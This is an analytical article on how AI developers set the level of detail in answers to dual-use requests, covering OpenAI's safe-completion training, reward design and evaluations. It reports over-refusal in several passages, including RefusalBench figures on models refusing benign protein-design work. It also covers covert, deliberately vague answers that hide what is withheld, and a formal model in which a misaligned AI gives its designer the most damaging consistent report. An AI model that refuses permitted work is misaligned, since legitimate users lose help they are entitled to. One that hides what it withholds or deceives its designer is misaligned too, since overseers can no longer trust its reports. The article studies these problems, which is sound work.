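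ΔL is high for a software flaw, because exact detail greatly helps the programmer who has to fix it. For the centrifuge, ΔL is close to zero, at least if the legitimate user is planning for civil defense. An engineer at a civilian enrichment plant would need the detail, but Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out benefits other than security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. They intended their framework as one input to a publication decision, and it contains no measurements.

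They developed it in response to an argument about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would not immediately release the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, because people might use them to mass-produce plausible false text. Other researchers objected with arguments from computer security, including that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders need to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that partial publication was futile.

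Shevlane and Dafoe replied that one should consider all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The students' success showed that people with their training could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had published, not that the average scammer could. Remedies are also harder to find when an attack exploits ordinary social life. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change the fact that people recognize one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

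Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe excluded this argument from the decision and proposed asking what rule one would want the whole field to follow. This applies the many-users test to those who answer questions instead of those who ask them. It avoids having every provider treat its own contribution as negligible, but it can also lead a single careful provider to turn away legitimate users while misusers go elsewhere.

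Unlike a publication, an answer in a private conversation does not alert the vendor or the other people at risk, so its defensive value depends on whether the person asking can fix something. If they can, the benefit may extend far beyond them, because an engineer who repairs a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. Knowledge of an attack can also spread if a misuser passes it on.

Separation seems to work fairly well for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Moving to the unaffected standards is slow, and both companies now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Knowing the withheld methods would do little to speed up such a move, but an attacker would struggle without them. Some defenders still lose from the secrecy, because an organization with several older systems cannot tell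 from the announcement which one is most exposed.

### Telling an adviser who may be friend or foe

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a formal result on how much to reveal to a receiver whose intentions are unknown. In its model, a human designer, such as a hospital, decides which facts about patients to show an AI that advises on treatment, so the human withholds information from the AI rather than the reverse. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one gives the most damaging report that is consistent with what the designer already knows, because the designer would detect an inconsistency.

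Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows what share p of patients need treatment but not which ones. The designer can show the AI an additional attribute, such as the timing of irregular heartbeats, but does not know how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports the relationship, and the designer then treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment, according to the report.

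Suppose p is 0.3 and the attribute singles out 10% of patients. At best, all of them need treatment and the AI says so, for a payoff of 0.1. At worst, none of them do and the AI claims that they do, for a payoff of −0.1. The AI cannot get the other 90% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them, or at least 45% of all patients, need treatment, and the designer knows that only 30% do. The size of the group therefore limits both the good and the damage that the AI can do.

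If the attribute singles out a share q, the best and worst payoffs are q and −q. A designer who puts weight α on the worst case gets (1 − α)q − αq, or (1 − 2α)q. When α is below one half, this rises with q, so the designer should let the AI influence as many patients as could need treatment, which the paper calls the trust point. When α is above one half, it falls with q, and the designer should tell the AI nothing, which is the distrust point. Anything in between is optimal only when α is exactly one half. Fudenberg and Liang note that one can read α as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

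The four-state example gave the same all-or-nothing answer when both groups needed the exact state. In both cases, each additional bit of information helps the two groups in a fixed proportion, so if the first bit is worth giving, the last one is too. The threshold is one half here only because a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did 999 times as much harm, the threshold would be one misaligned AI in 1,000, which matches the earlier break-even point.

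An intermediate amount of detail can be best when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. If 40% need it (p = 0.4), an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60% could let an aligned AI identify exactly who needs treatment, for a payoff of 0.4. But a misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known average of 40%, so the designer treats the larger group, and in the worst case none of them need it, for a payoff of −0.6. An attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients limits the best and worst payoffs to about 0.2 and −0.2.

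| Weight on the worst case, for p = 0.4 | Best choice | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Trust point | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Hedge point | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Above 1/2 | Distrust point | 0 | 0 |

Moving from the hedge point to the trust point adds 0.2 to the best payoff and subtracts 0.4 from the worst. The last part of the information is twice as useful to a foe as to a friend, so it is worth withholding.

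Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how strongly the attributes can predict who needs treatment. If no more than a third of patients need treatment and the designer gives the worst case an intermediate weight, the best choice is to identify a small group of patients who definitely need treatment and pool all the rest. The AI then learns very little about the pooled patients.

This supports partial disclosure only by analogy. The designer in the model can check the AI's report against known facts, whereas a developer seldom sees what a user does with an answer. The model also compares the best and worst possible outcomes, choosing the relationship between attributes and need to suit the friend or the foe, so we can infer little from it about typical outcomes. And the designer does not know how the attributes relate to treatment, while someone explaining a lock usually knows roughly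 what each detail is for.

### Conditions for separation, and objections to them

A coarser answer separates legitimate users from misusers only if the missing detail matters little to legitimate users. If it doesn't matter to them at all, the coarse answer is better than the full one, whatever the share of misusers and the harm they do. A developer then needs to estimate that share and harm only to choose between the coarse answer and a refusal.

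Some legitimate users need the same detail as people seeking misuse, and they are often the ones whose work matters most. A coarser answer can therefore be the wrong choice even if it suits 90% of legitimate users, and counting every user equally can hide this. In the mixed example where 10% of legitimate users needed the exact state, full detail was best only if H was below about 100 times B. If each success in that 10% were worth 50 times as much as an ordinary one, because those users repair systems that many others depend on, the threshold would rise to about 5,000 times B.

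For a coarser answer to separate legitimate use from misuse, misusers must be unable to fill in the missing detail through trial and error, their own expertise or another source. An answerer can judge this only roughly, because it depends on who the misusers are. The same omission may stop a beginner, delay a competent amateur and make no difference to an expert, and the harm each could do may vary just as widely.

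Finally, the harm that misusers can still do with the coarse answer has to be smaller than its benefit to everyone else. That depends on the share of askers who are misusers, which developers don't know. The right figure to use is the average share, weighted by probability, rather than the most likely one, because gains and losses are proportional to the share. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one asker in a million is a misuser and a 10% chance that one in 100 is. The average share is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the less likely case, so the break-even is about 1,000 when both groups need the same detail. Using the most likely share would give a break-even close to a million. The share can also change in response to the rule, because misusers have a reason to go wherever they get the most detail.

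The same difficulty is worse for the harm H. As Linder and colleagues argued, a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, so an average from ordinary incidents can be far too low. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no incidents to average, so any figure for H is a judgment about how likely and how bad it would be. Comparing H with B also means expressing deaths, stolen money, saved working hours and a student's better understanding in one unit, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about how to do that.

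## Writing the levels down and training a model to keep to them

A developer has to make such judgments in advance, write them down, and train a model to apply them to millions of requests that no employee will read. The best-documented attempt is OpenAI's safe-completion method, which the company introduced in August 2025 in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues published the policy change, the training method and the test results.

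### Why the wording decided the answer

OpenAI used refusal training to teach its earlier models either to comply fully with a risky request or to refuse it, based on the request alone. The models learned a good deal about when to refuse but little about what makes an answer unsafe. Once a model classified a request as innocent, nothing in this training limited the detail in its answer.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same technical specifications and an estimate of how often ignition will fail, but one is worded like an exercise from an engineering course, while the other opens by telling the model to explain how to light the material from far away. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained reasoning model, answered the engineering version with full calculations and a parts list, and refused the how-to version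 in one sentence. In its reasoning, it treated the first as a technical design problem and the second as a request for help with an explosive or incendiary device.

Either verdict might be defensible by itself, but the two are inconsistent because both answers would contain the same information. A misuser can also choose their wording freely. In information design terms, wording is cheap talk, so a rule that relies on it mostly sorts people by how they happen to phrase things.

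Suppose a model refuses whenever it estimates the chance of ill intent at above 50%. A rewording that moves the estimate from 49% to 51% changes the response from a full answer to a refusal, although the expected harm and benefit have hardly changed. Moving the threshold only shifts the losses between legitimate users who are refused and people endangered by harmful answers. In biology, the choice was between refusing all virology questions and risking some dangerous answers.

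For the engineering version, GPT-5 instead declined to give the specifications or the failure estimate and explained why. It then referred the user to fire codes, licensed supervision, certified equipment and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. Most of this response refers the user elsewhere rather than giving a less detailed version of the calculation. That may be enough for a professional, and a supplier can see who is asking, which a chatbot cannot. It is much less useful to a student with a physics problem, who has no supplier to ask.

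### Response modes and the line between them

OpenAI trained the model to choose among three response modes:

| Response mode | When it applies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The request is harmless and poses no material risk | A full answer |
| Safe-completion | The policy restricts the content but does not forbid it outright | High-level guidance without operational detail |
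| Refusal with redirection | The model cannot safely help even in part | A brief reason and constructive alternatives |

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior, which covers most dual-use prompts. Under the old version, a model refused any request that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means that the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The test has therefore moved from the request to the answer. Yuan and colleagues list four of the dimensions that count:

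- procedural guidance, the kind of operational detail that most people have in mind;
- troubleshooting, which supplies skill as well as facts;
- disclosure of sensitive data;
- ideation, or helping someone come up with a plan.

Highly actionable or targeted support on any of these is unsafe, while general assistance remains allowed. Including ideation matters because even a vague answer with no instructions can be unsafe if it helps a wrongdoer choose what to do. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard.

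Like uplift, meaningful facilitation needs a baseline, but the published description doesn't include one. The barrier could be the one facing a novice with a search engine or the one facing a trained chemist with a library, so whoever applies the policy has to choose.

One rule still depends on the request. If a user expresses a clear intent to do harm, such as blowing up a building, the model should politely refuse even when the information is high-level and the policy would otherwise allow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, justifies this rule on the grounds that helping would implicitly endorse the behavior. In its example, the model refuses to give the volume of a spherical bomb to a user who wants help building one, but gives a user who merely asks for the volume the number and a short warning. The rule cannot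 be meant to keep the formula secret, because school geometry books contain it. The rule also looks weak as protection, because a misuser can avoid the refusal by not mentioning the purpose.

The rule may still prevent some harm, since impulsive people do announce what they are about to do. The many-users test also gives a different result for a message that includes such an announcement, because fewer innocent people send it. When intent is unclear, the same document instructs models to assume the best unless another rule forbids the answer. It also forbids them to ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would do little good, since a misuser can give whatever reply works.

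### Published rules on detail

The information hazards section of the October 2025 Model Spec bars "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts without "detailed step-by-step instructions, calculations, or strategic insights" that could increase the risk. For an illegal drug, the model may describe the substance in general terms, name its components and explain the dangers and the law. It may not give quantities, temperatures or times, even for historical or educational purposes. Users and outside developers cannot override these rules.

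An exception for text that users supply is based on uplift. A model may translate, summarize or reformat dangerous material that a user pastes into the conversation, because the user already has it and the added risk is minimal. It must not correct the material, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details, because any of these would give the user something new.

The public wording stays general partly because precise wording would be dangerous. OpenAI notes that some detailed policies against revealing information hazards contain those hazards themselves, so it may keep them confidential. A list of exactly which facts a model must withhold on a topic would help someone who wanted to misuse them. The published policy is therefore a coarser version of the rule in force. This limits its value as a commitment, because outsiders can't check whether a model stops exactly at the limit set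 by the internal rule, even though they can check that it gives no recipe.

OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes the update of 18 August 2026 as dealing mainly with teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do, and mentions no change to the rules on information hazards. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, including harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The new version also covers how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user intends.

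The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The red lines, which include helping to create biological or nuclear weapons, had not changed, and the new document was similar in practice to the old one. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. This would be a real shortcoming for levels of detail, because words such as "detailed" and "actionable" can be interpreted in many ways, and borderline examples are the natural way to clarify them.

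Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists mainly of rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character. The two companies allow fairly similar levels of detail, and OpenAI would draw the line in much the same place as Anthropic does in its example of household chemicals. But OpenAI mostly fixes in advance which kinds of content count as too detailed, while Anthropic has the model weigh the likely senders, the severity of the harm and the availability of the information each time. Fixed rules are easier to predict and check. Case-by-case judgment can allow detail for a legitimate user who needs it, but it also lets users persuade the model to give detail it should withhold.

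### Turning the policy into behavior

OpenAI uses two stages of training to teach a model to follow a written policy. The training builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier method that taught o1 and o3 to reason about written safety rules before answering.

The supervised stage gives the model examples to imitate. OpenAI produces them as follows:

1. It takes a safety-related prompt and attaches the written policy for that category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, with an instruction to consult the policy and choose a response mode.
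2. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, acts as a judge and filters out examples with unsafe answers.
4. The model in training learns from the original prompt, without the policy attached, together with the reasoning and the answer.

The reasoning refers to rules that no longer appear in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules. In one published example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. In its reasoning, the model identifies this as a request for help with theft, which the policy disallows. It then declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

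Reinforcement learning follows. The model now writes its own answers, and scores for those answers shape its later behavior. Two reward models, which are models built to do the scoring, read the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. One gives a safety score s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for borderline cases. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

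r = h × s

The scores in this table are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with a moderate policy violation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| General, within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Full instructions, severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The general answer earns more than twice the reward of the detailed one, which would need a safety score above two-thirds to earn more. Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the full instructions would still have earned half the maximum reward.

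However, the bare refusal earns a lower reward than the moderate violation. If those were the only options, the formula would push the model toward breaking the policy a little. OpenAI deals with this by counting indirect as well as direct helpfulness. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives, so the model can still earn a good reward when a full answer would lose too much on safety.

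The reward also cannot fall below zero, so a catastrophic answer earns the same as a harmless but useless one. Suppose a detailed answer has h = 0.9, and the model cannot tell whether the safety score will be 1 or 0. If the chance of a 0 is p, the average reward is 0.9(1 − p), which exceeds the general answer's 0.6 whenever p is below one-third. It would be absurd to accept a one-in-three risk of a severe violation in exchange for somewhat more help with a question about a weapon that could kill thousands. The formula alone gives such harm too little weight, so strict scoring on those topics or safeguards outside the model must make up the difference. OpenAI mentions blocking requests and monitoring for unusual activity as further precautions.

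Neither score includes the quantities from the previous section, such as the share of misusers among the people who send a prompt or how much each group loses from a missing detail. People have to weigh those when they write the policy, and s measures only how well an answer complies with it. If they put the line in the wrong place, training will still teach the model to keep to it.

Other developers have combined helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Some researchers give each its own weight, and others train for helpfulness while keeping measured harm within a limit. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in February 2025 that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it preferred responses that both complied with policy and were more helpful, though without an explicit formula of this kind.

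### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 anonymized prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered every prompt four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, including in biology and cybersecurity. The rest involved sexual content, hate or sensitive information.

Automated graders sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious by their wording alone, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. They scored helpfulness as 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice, 3 for a partial answer or a useful alternative, and 4 for a full answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the intent grader tended to be cautious and labeled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so the "malicious" group probably includes some prompts from legitimate users.

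The study compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled the smaller o4-mini, and only the type of safety training differed. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on every type of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

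Helpfulness rose in both pairs. The controlled model's largest gain, more than a full point, came on malicious prompts, but a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on the scale, so a model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals is almost certain to improve. The helpfulness average also leaves out unsafe answers. When o3 answered a dual-use prompt in full detail, the user may have found the answer very helpful, but it was excluded if the safety grader marked it unsafe. The results therefore show that safe answers became more useful, but not necessarily that users got more help overall.

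OpenAI also measured how harmful the unsafe answers were. Another automated grader, which was not given the policy, rated the harm in each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its severity and likelihood. Unsafe answers from the models with safe-completion training were more often in the milder categories.

The clearest figures come from a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. In the production pair, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

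These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they can mislead. If a model stopped making its mildest mistakes but still made its worst ones, its share of serious mistakes would rise even though it had become safer. Here the percentages, if anything, understate the improvement, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers in total. This means o3 must have given unsafe answers with moderate or high harm at least 2.9 times as often as GPT-5 Thinking did. For the main set of prompts, the paper's appendix also gives the severity for all answers, and the shift toward milder harm appears there too.

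Finally, OpenAI had people compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| Production pair: safe or borderline safe | 85% | 90% |
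| Production pair: more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |

Reviewers rated the remaining helpfulness comparisons as ties. The share of answers they rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower with safe-completion training in the controlled pair and 50% lower in the production pair. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when OpenAI asked which answer best balanced helping the user with avoiding harm.

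The human ratings are valuable because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. The reward models and the automated safety graders all worked from that policy, so a model could have done well by learning the policy's quirks. But OpenAI recruited the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and a person without specialist training may not notice which sentence in a biology answer matters for safety. The safety differences are also modest. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rose by 0.06 in the controlled pair and 0.13 in the production pair.

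### How much of the gain came from the training

The comparison between the two production models, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, is more impressive but provides weaker evidence, because the models differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training. A more capable model may follow any policy better.

A later OpenAI study suggests that this is a real possibility. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well the company's models follow the whole Model Spec, including the parts on honesty, conflicting instructions and the quality of work. An automated grader checked the models' answers to 596 prompts. The compliance rate was 80% for o3 and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. This nine-point gain in overall compliance is about the same as GPT-5 Thinking's safety gain on dual-use prompts. The two tests measure different things, so the gains can't be subtracted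 from each other. Still, the nine-point safety gain doesn't stand out enough to credit it to safe-completion training.

The controlled pair of models provides more direct evidence on this question and supports the smaller claim that safe-completion training improves safety on dual-use prompts and makes safe answers more useful. On malicious prompts about illicit behavior, however, the model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than the one with refusal training. Yuan and colleagues argue that these extra failures were probably of low severity. Some are to be expected, because a model trained to offer something useful will sometimes offer too much where a flat refusal would have been safe.

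In all of these tests, graders judged only the text of the answers. None of the tests measured what people could do after reading them, so the results don't estimate uplift. A grader can recognize a quantity or a list of steps, but not what it adds for a particular reader. The graders also scored one answer at a time, so the tests don't show how much a user could piece together from several.

### Independent and later tests

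The progress that Guo and Wolfe measured did not continue with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in their March 2026 comparison, which complied 87% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5 Thinking. They tested simple everyday situations rather than deliberate attempts to trick the model, and they did not weight the prompts by importance. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the highest score, was also the grader.

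Outside OpenAI, Uppaal and colleagues tested more directly whether models still react to wording. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. They gave the prompts to GPT-5.4 and 19 other models from several companies, and had one of the 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade all the answers.

On average, models still answered all five wordings of a dual-use question safely in only 53% of the sets. In 21% every answer was unsafe, and in 25% some answers were safe and others unsafe, depending on the wording. No model did well on every measure of consistency.

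The researchers also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. Refusals were very rare.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete, after reframing the request as a safer task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

At face value, high-level answers were slightly more dangerous than direct ones. Coarsening alone cannot explain this, because by Blackwell's theorem a coarser answer to the same question is never more useful to a misuser. Models probably chose high-level answers more often for riskier questions, in which case the two rows describe different questions. The grader may also have reacted to the topic. The figures do show that general answers often kept something the grader considered harmful, such as a mechanism or a weak point.

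Uppaal and colleagues conclude that models should reframe risky requests instead of answering them more vaguely. GPT-5's fireworks reply, which lists questions for a supplier, is an example of reframing. The low unsafe rate supports this advice, but it may again be partly due to the kinds of questions that are easy to reframe. It also isn't always clear what counts as reframing. In one exchange that the October 2025 Model Spec approves, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb. The model declines, then discusses the general engineering process for activating harmless devices from a distance, which is a safer task on much the same topic.

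Models were also more consistently safe on requests for plans and procedures, where the danger is easy to see, than on explanations and troubleshooting. A policy that concentrates on step-by-step instructions would miss many of the unsafe answers, which supports OpenAI's decision to count troubleshooting and ideation as facilitation.

The exact percentages warrant caution. Models generated the prompts, so they may not resemble what real users ask. The researchers compared the automated grader with four computer science students on 120 prompts. For dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the students differed from one another by 0.56. OpenAI says it has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

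In a final test, the researchers took the dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had failed to identify the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though its original replies had included unsafe detail. Clearer rules and better examples could help a model that fails to identify the risk, but they would do less for one that can already choose the right kind of response and doesn't keep to it when writing the answer.

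## Checking what a partial answer costs legitimate users

Whether a less detailed answer is worth giving depends partly on how much the missing detail would have raised legitimate users' chance of success (ΔL). OpenAI's helpfulness scores don't measure this because they rate only the text of an answer. Other researchers have asked people how they feel about partial answers, or counted how often models refuse legitimate requests.

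### How people rated vague answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate chatbot answers to eight questions each, for 3,840 ratings in all. They gave each participant an innocent motive for four questions and a malicious one for the other four. For a question about preventing network intrusions, the innocent role was an IT specialist protecting an employer, and the malicious one was a hacker hoping to get past the defenses.

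GPT-4o had written the answers in advance using five strategies, one of which was to answer in full. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and the table shows how far the average for each of the other four strategies differed from the average for a full answer.

| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal, with no reason | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
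| Refusal with an explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection: declines, then offers related information | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance: general information only | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

People preferred full answers, but on every measure partial compliance lost less than half as many points as a direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues describe this as reducing negative perceptions by over 50%.

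These averages combine the two roles, but this section is about legitimate users. The study's regression results imply that helpfulness fell by 1.56 points with a partial answer and by 4.05 with a direct refusal for participants with innocent motives. For those with malicious motives, it fell by 1.28 and 3.30.

Zheng and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from the same regression, that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. But the regression includes a term for whether the response suited the motive, and the other terms completely determine its value. The individual coefficients therefore have no unique values, although the averages they add up to are unique.

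The study also reports that participants' motive had a negligible effect on their ratings. Motive explained at most 2.3% of the variation that the other predictors left over, while the match between the answer and the participant's expectations explained up to 73%. However, one of those other predictors was what the participant thought the chatbot should have done given the motive, so it already accounted for some of the motive's influence. Motive clearly affected the average ratings in at least one case, as participants rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more ethically appropriate when their motive was malicious.

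### Satisfaction and usefulness

Participants played a role for a few minutes and rated how helpful an answer was for the motive shown on the screen. They never had to complete a task with the answer, such as protecting a network. They also could not ask follow-up questions, which is how real users often discover that an answer was not detailed enough.

Most of the questions were about mundane topics, such as the benefits of a balanced diet, how vaccines work, classic jokes and how to light a fire without matches. A general answer to a question about diet may be nearly as good as a detailed one, so the small loss in ratings is unsurprising. But a locksmith who needs the exact weakness of a lock, or an engineer repairing a software flaw, could find a general answer useless. The study is good evidence that people dislike flat refusals of ordinary questions, but weak evidence about specialists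 who need operational detail.

A reader may also be dissatisfied with an answer that contains everything they need, because they can see that it is short. Satisfaction alone is a poor guide to setting levels of detail. Participants with malicious motives also liked full answers best, so a developer who tried only to please users would always give full answers.

Zheng and colleagues then tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, without such instructions. They used their own questions and 440 others that sounded more harmful, and gave an innocent motive, a malicious one or none. The models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. They refused more when the stated motive was malicious, but partial compliance was then the rarest strategy.

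One likely reason is how developers train models. The researchers also tested five reward models, which score answers during training, and used GPT-4o as a sixth judge. These often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusal strategies, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Training on such scores would push a model away from partial compliance, the strategy people preferred. All nine language models predate safe-completion training, so newer models may behave differently.

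### Saying that something is missing

The partial answers in this study were covert. GPT-4o was instructed to write a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without saying that it was refusing part of the request. Participants could tell that they had received less, since they rated these answers 1.34 points less compliant than full ones, but they were not told that the vagueness was deliberate.

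Participants nevertheless rated the covert answers about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. They were rating how transparent the chatbot *seemed* about what it chose to disclose, and a smooth, general answer evidently seemed open enough. User ratings therefore can't show whether a chatbot is being honest about withholding information.

A safe-completion can give the same general information and say that it leaves out the specifics. Claude's constitution requires this kind of openness. It also helps users, because someone who knows an answer is incomplete can look elsewhere, ask a colleague or postpone a decision. Without that notice, a building manager who reads a vague account of lock weaknesses might conclude that no more specific advice exists and leave the locks alone.

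Partial answers can also reduce trust. Once people learn that a chatbot is sometimes vague on purpose, they have reason to doubt its other vague answers, including those that are vague only because the evidence is unclear.

One argument against telling users about a safeguard is that the notice marks what is sensitive, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows another difficulty. It had launched Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards that users could not see, separate from those for biology and cybersecurity. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed", so making them robust takes time. Invisible ones could be narrower, which let Anthropic ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic then called this the wrong tradeoff, apologized, and began telling users each time one of these safeguards sent their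 request to another model.

A notice that an answer is incomplete need not describe the missing detail. It reveals little if it appears whenever someone raises the restricted subject, whatever the true answer is.

We don't yet know how much being open about a partial answer lowers satisfaction. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, redirection was the closest to an open partial answer, and it lost about twice as many helpfulness points as the covert version. But the two also contained different information, so openness alone may not explain the gap. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points over refusing outright, which suggests that people value a reason when they can see that the chatbot is holding back.

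Most models already refuse openly. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the answers of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. The models refused in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partially in only 4%. In most of the remaining cases, a safety filter blocked the request. About 90% of the refusals included an explicit statement that the model would not do what the user asked.

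The 4% probably understates how often users got some help. Li and colleagues counted an answer as partial only if it delivered a recognizable part of what the user requested. They counted answers that gave safer information instead as refusals, and these made up 39% of all refusals. Some safe-completions would fall into that group.

Li and colleagues used harmful prompts, so their figures don't measure over-refusal. The wording of refusals still matters to a legitimate user whose question is mistaken for a harmful one. About 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could do, while only 6% cited the developer's policy. A virologist refused on ethical grounds is told that the question is wrong. A policy reason is more useful to someone deciding where to go next, because it makes clear that this particular service won't answer the question. Li and colleagues did not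 ask users what they thought of either kind of reason.

### Over-refusal in biology

Counts of refused tasks give a firmer measure of what legitimate users lose than ratings do, although they capture only the most obvious part of the loss. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. Forty-seven of the prompts targeted human proteins with no biosecurity flag, such as those that drug developers commonly study. Refusal rates on these benign prompts ranged from 0% to 91.5% across models.

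| Model | Refusals of benign prompts | Refusals of the riskiest prompts (dangerous toxins and pathogens) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Over-refusal was severe in some models, but 13 of the 19 refused 6% or less of benign requests. A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign, since Mistral Large 3 also refused almost none of the prompts about dangerous toxins and pathogens. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every prompt in the riskiest group, so the newer model's extra refusals of benign work brought no gain there.

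Weidener and colleagues also counted partial answers, which most refusal tests leave out. Across all the models, 20% of the responses to benign prompts were refusals, and roughly another 18% were partial or, much less often, evasive. Counting only refusals would have left out nearly half of the responses that gave a researcher less than a full answer.

Some of that second group is not over-cautious coarsening. A model may also leave out details because it doesn't know them or runs short of space. Among nine models that often gave partial answers to the riskiest prompts, the graders linked only 32% of those partial answers to safety. The share may well be lower for benign prompts.

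*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks that required AI agents to inspect data files and run analyses. Biologists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. The share of attempts at these tasks that ended in refusal ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of a model and the software that ran it.

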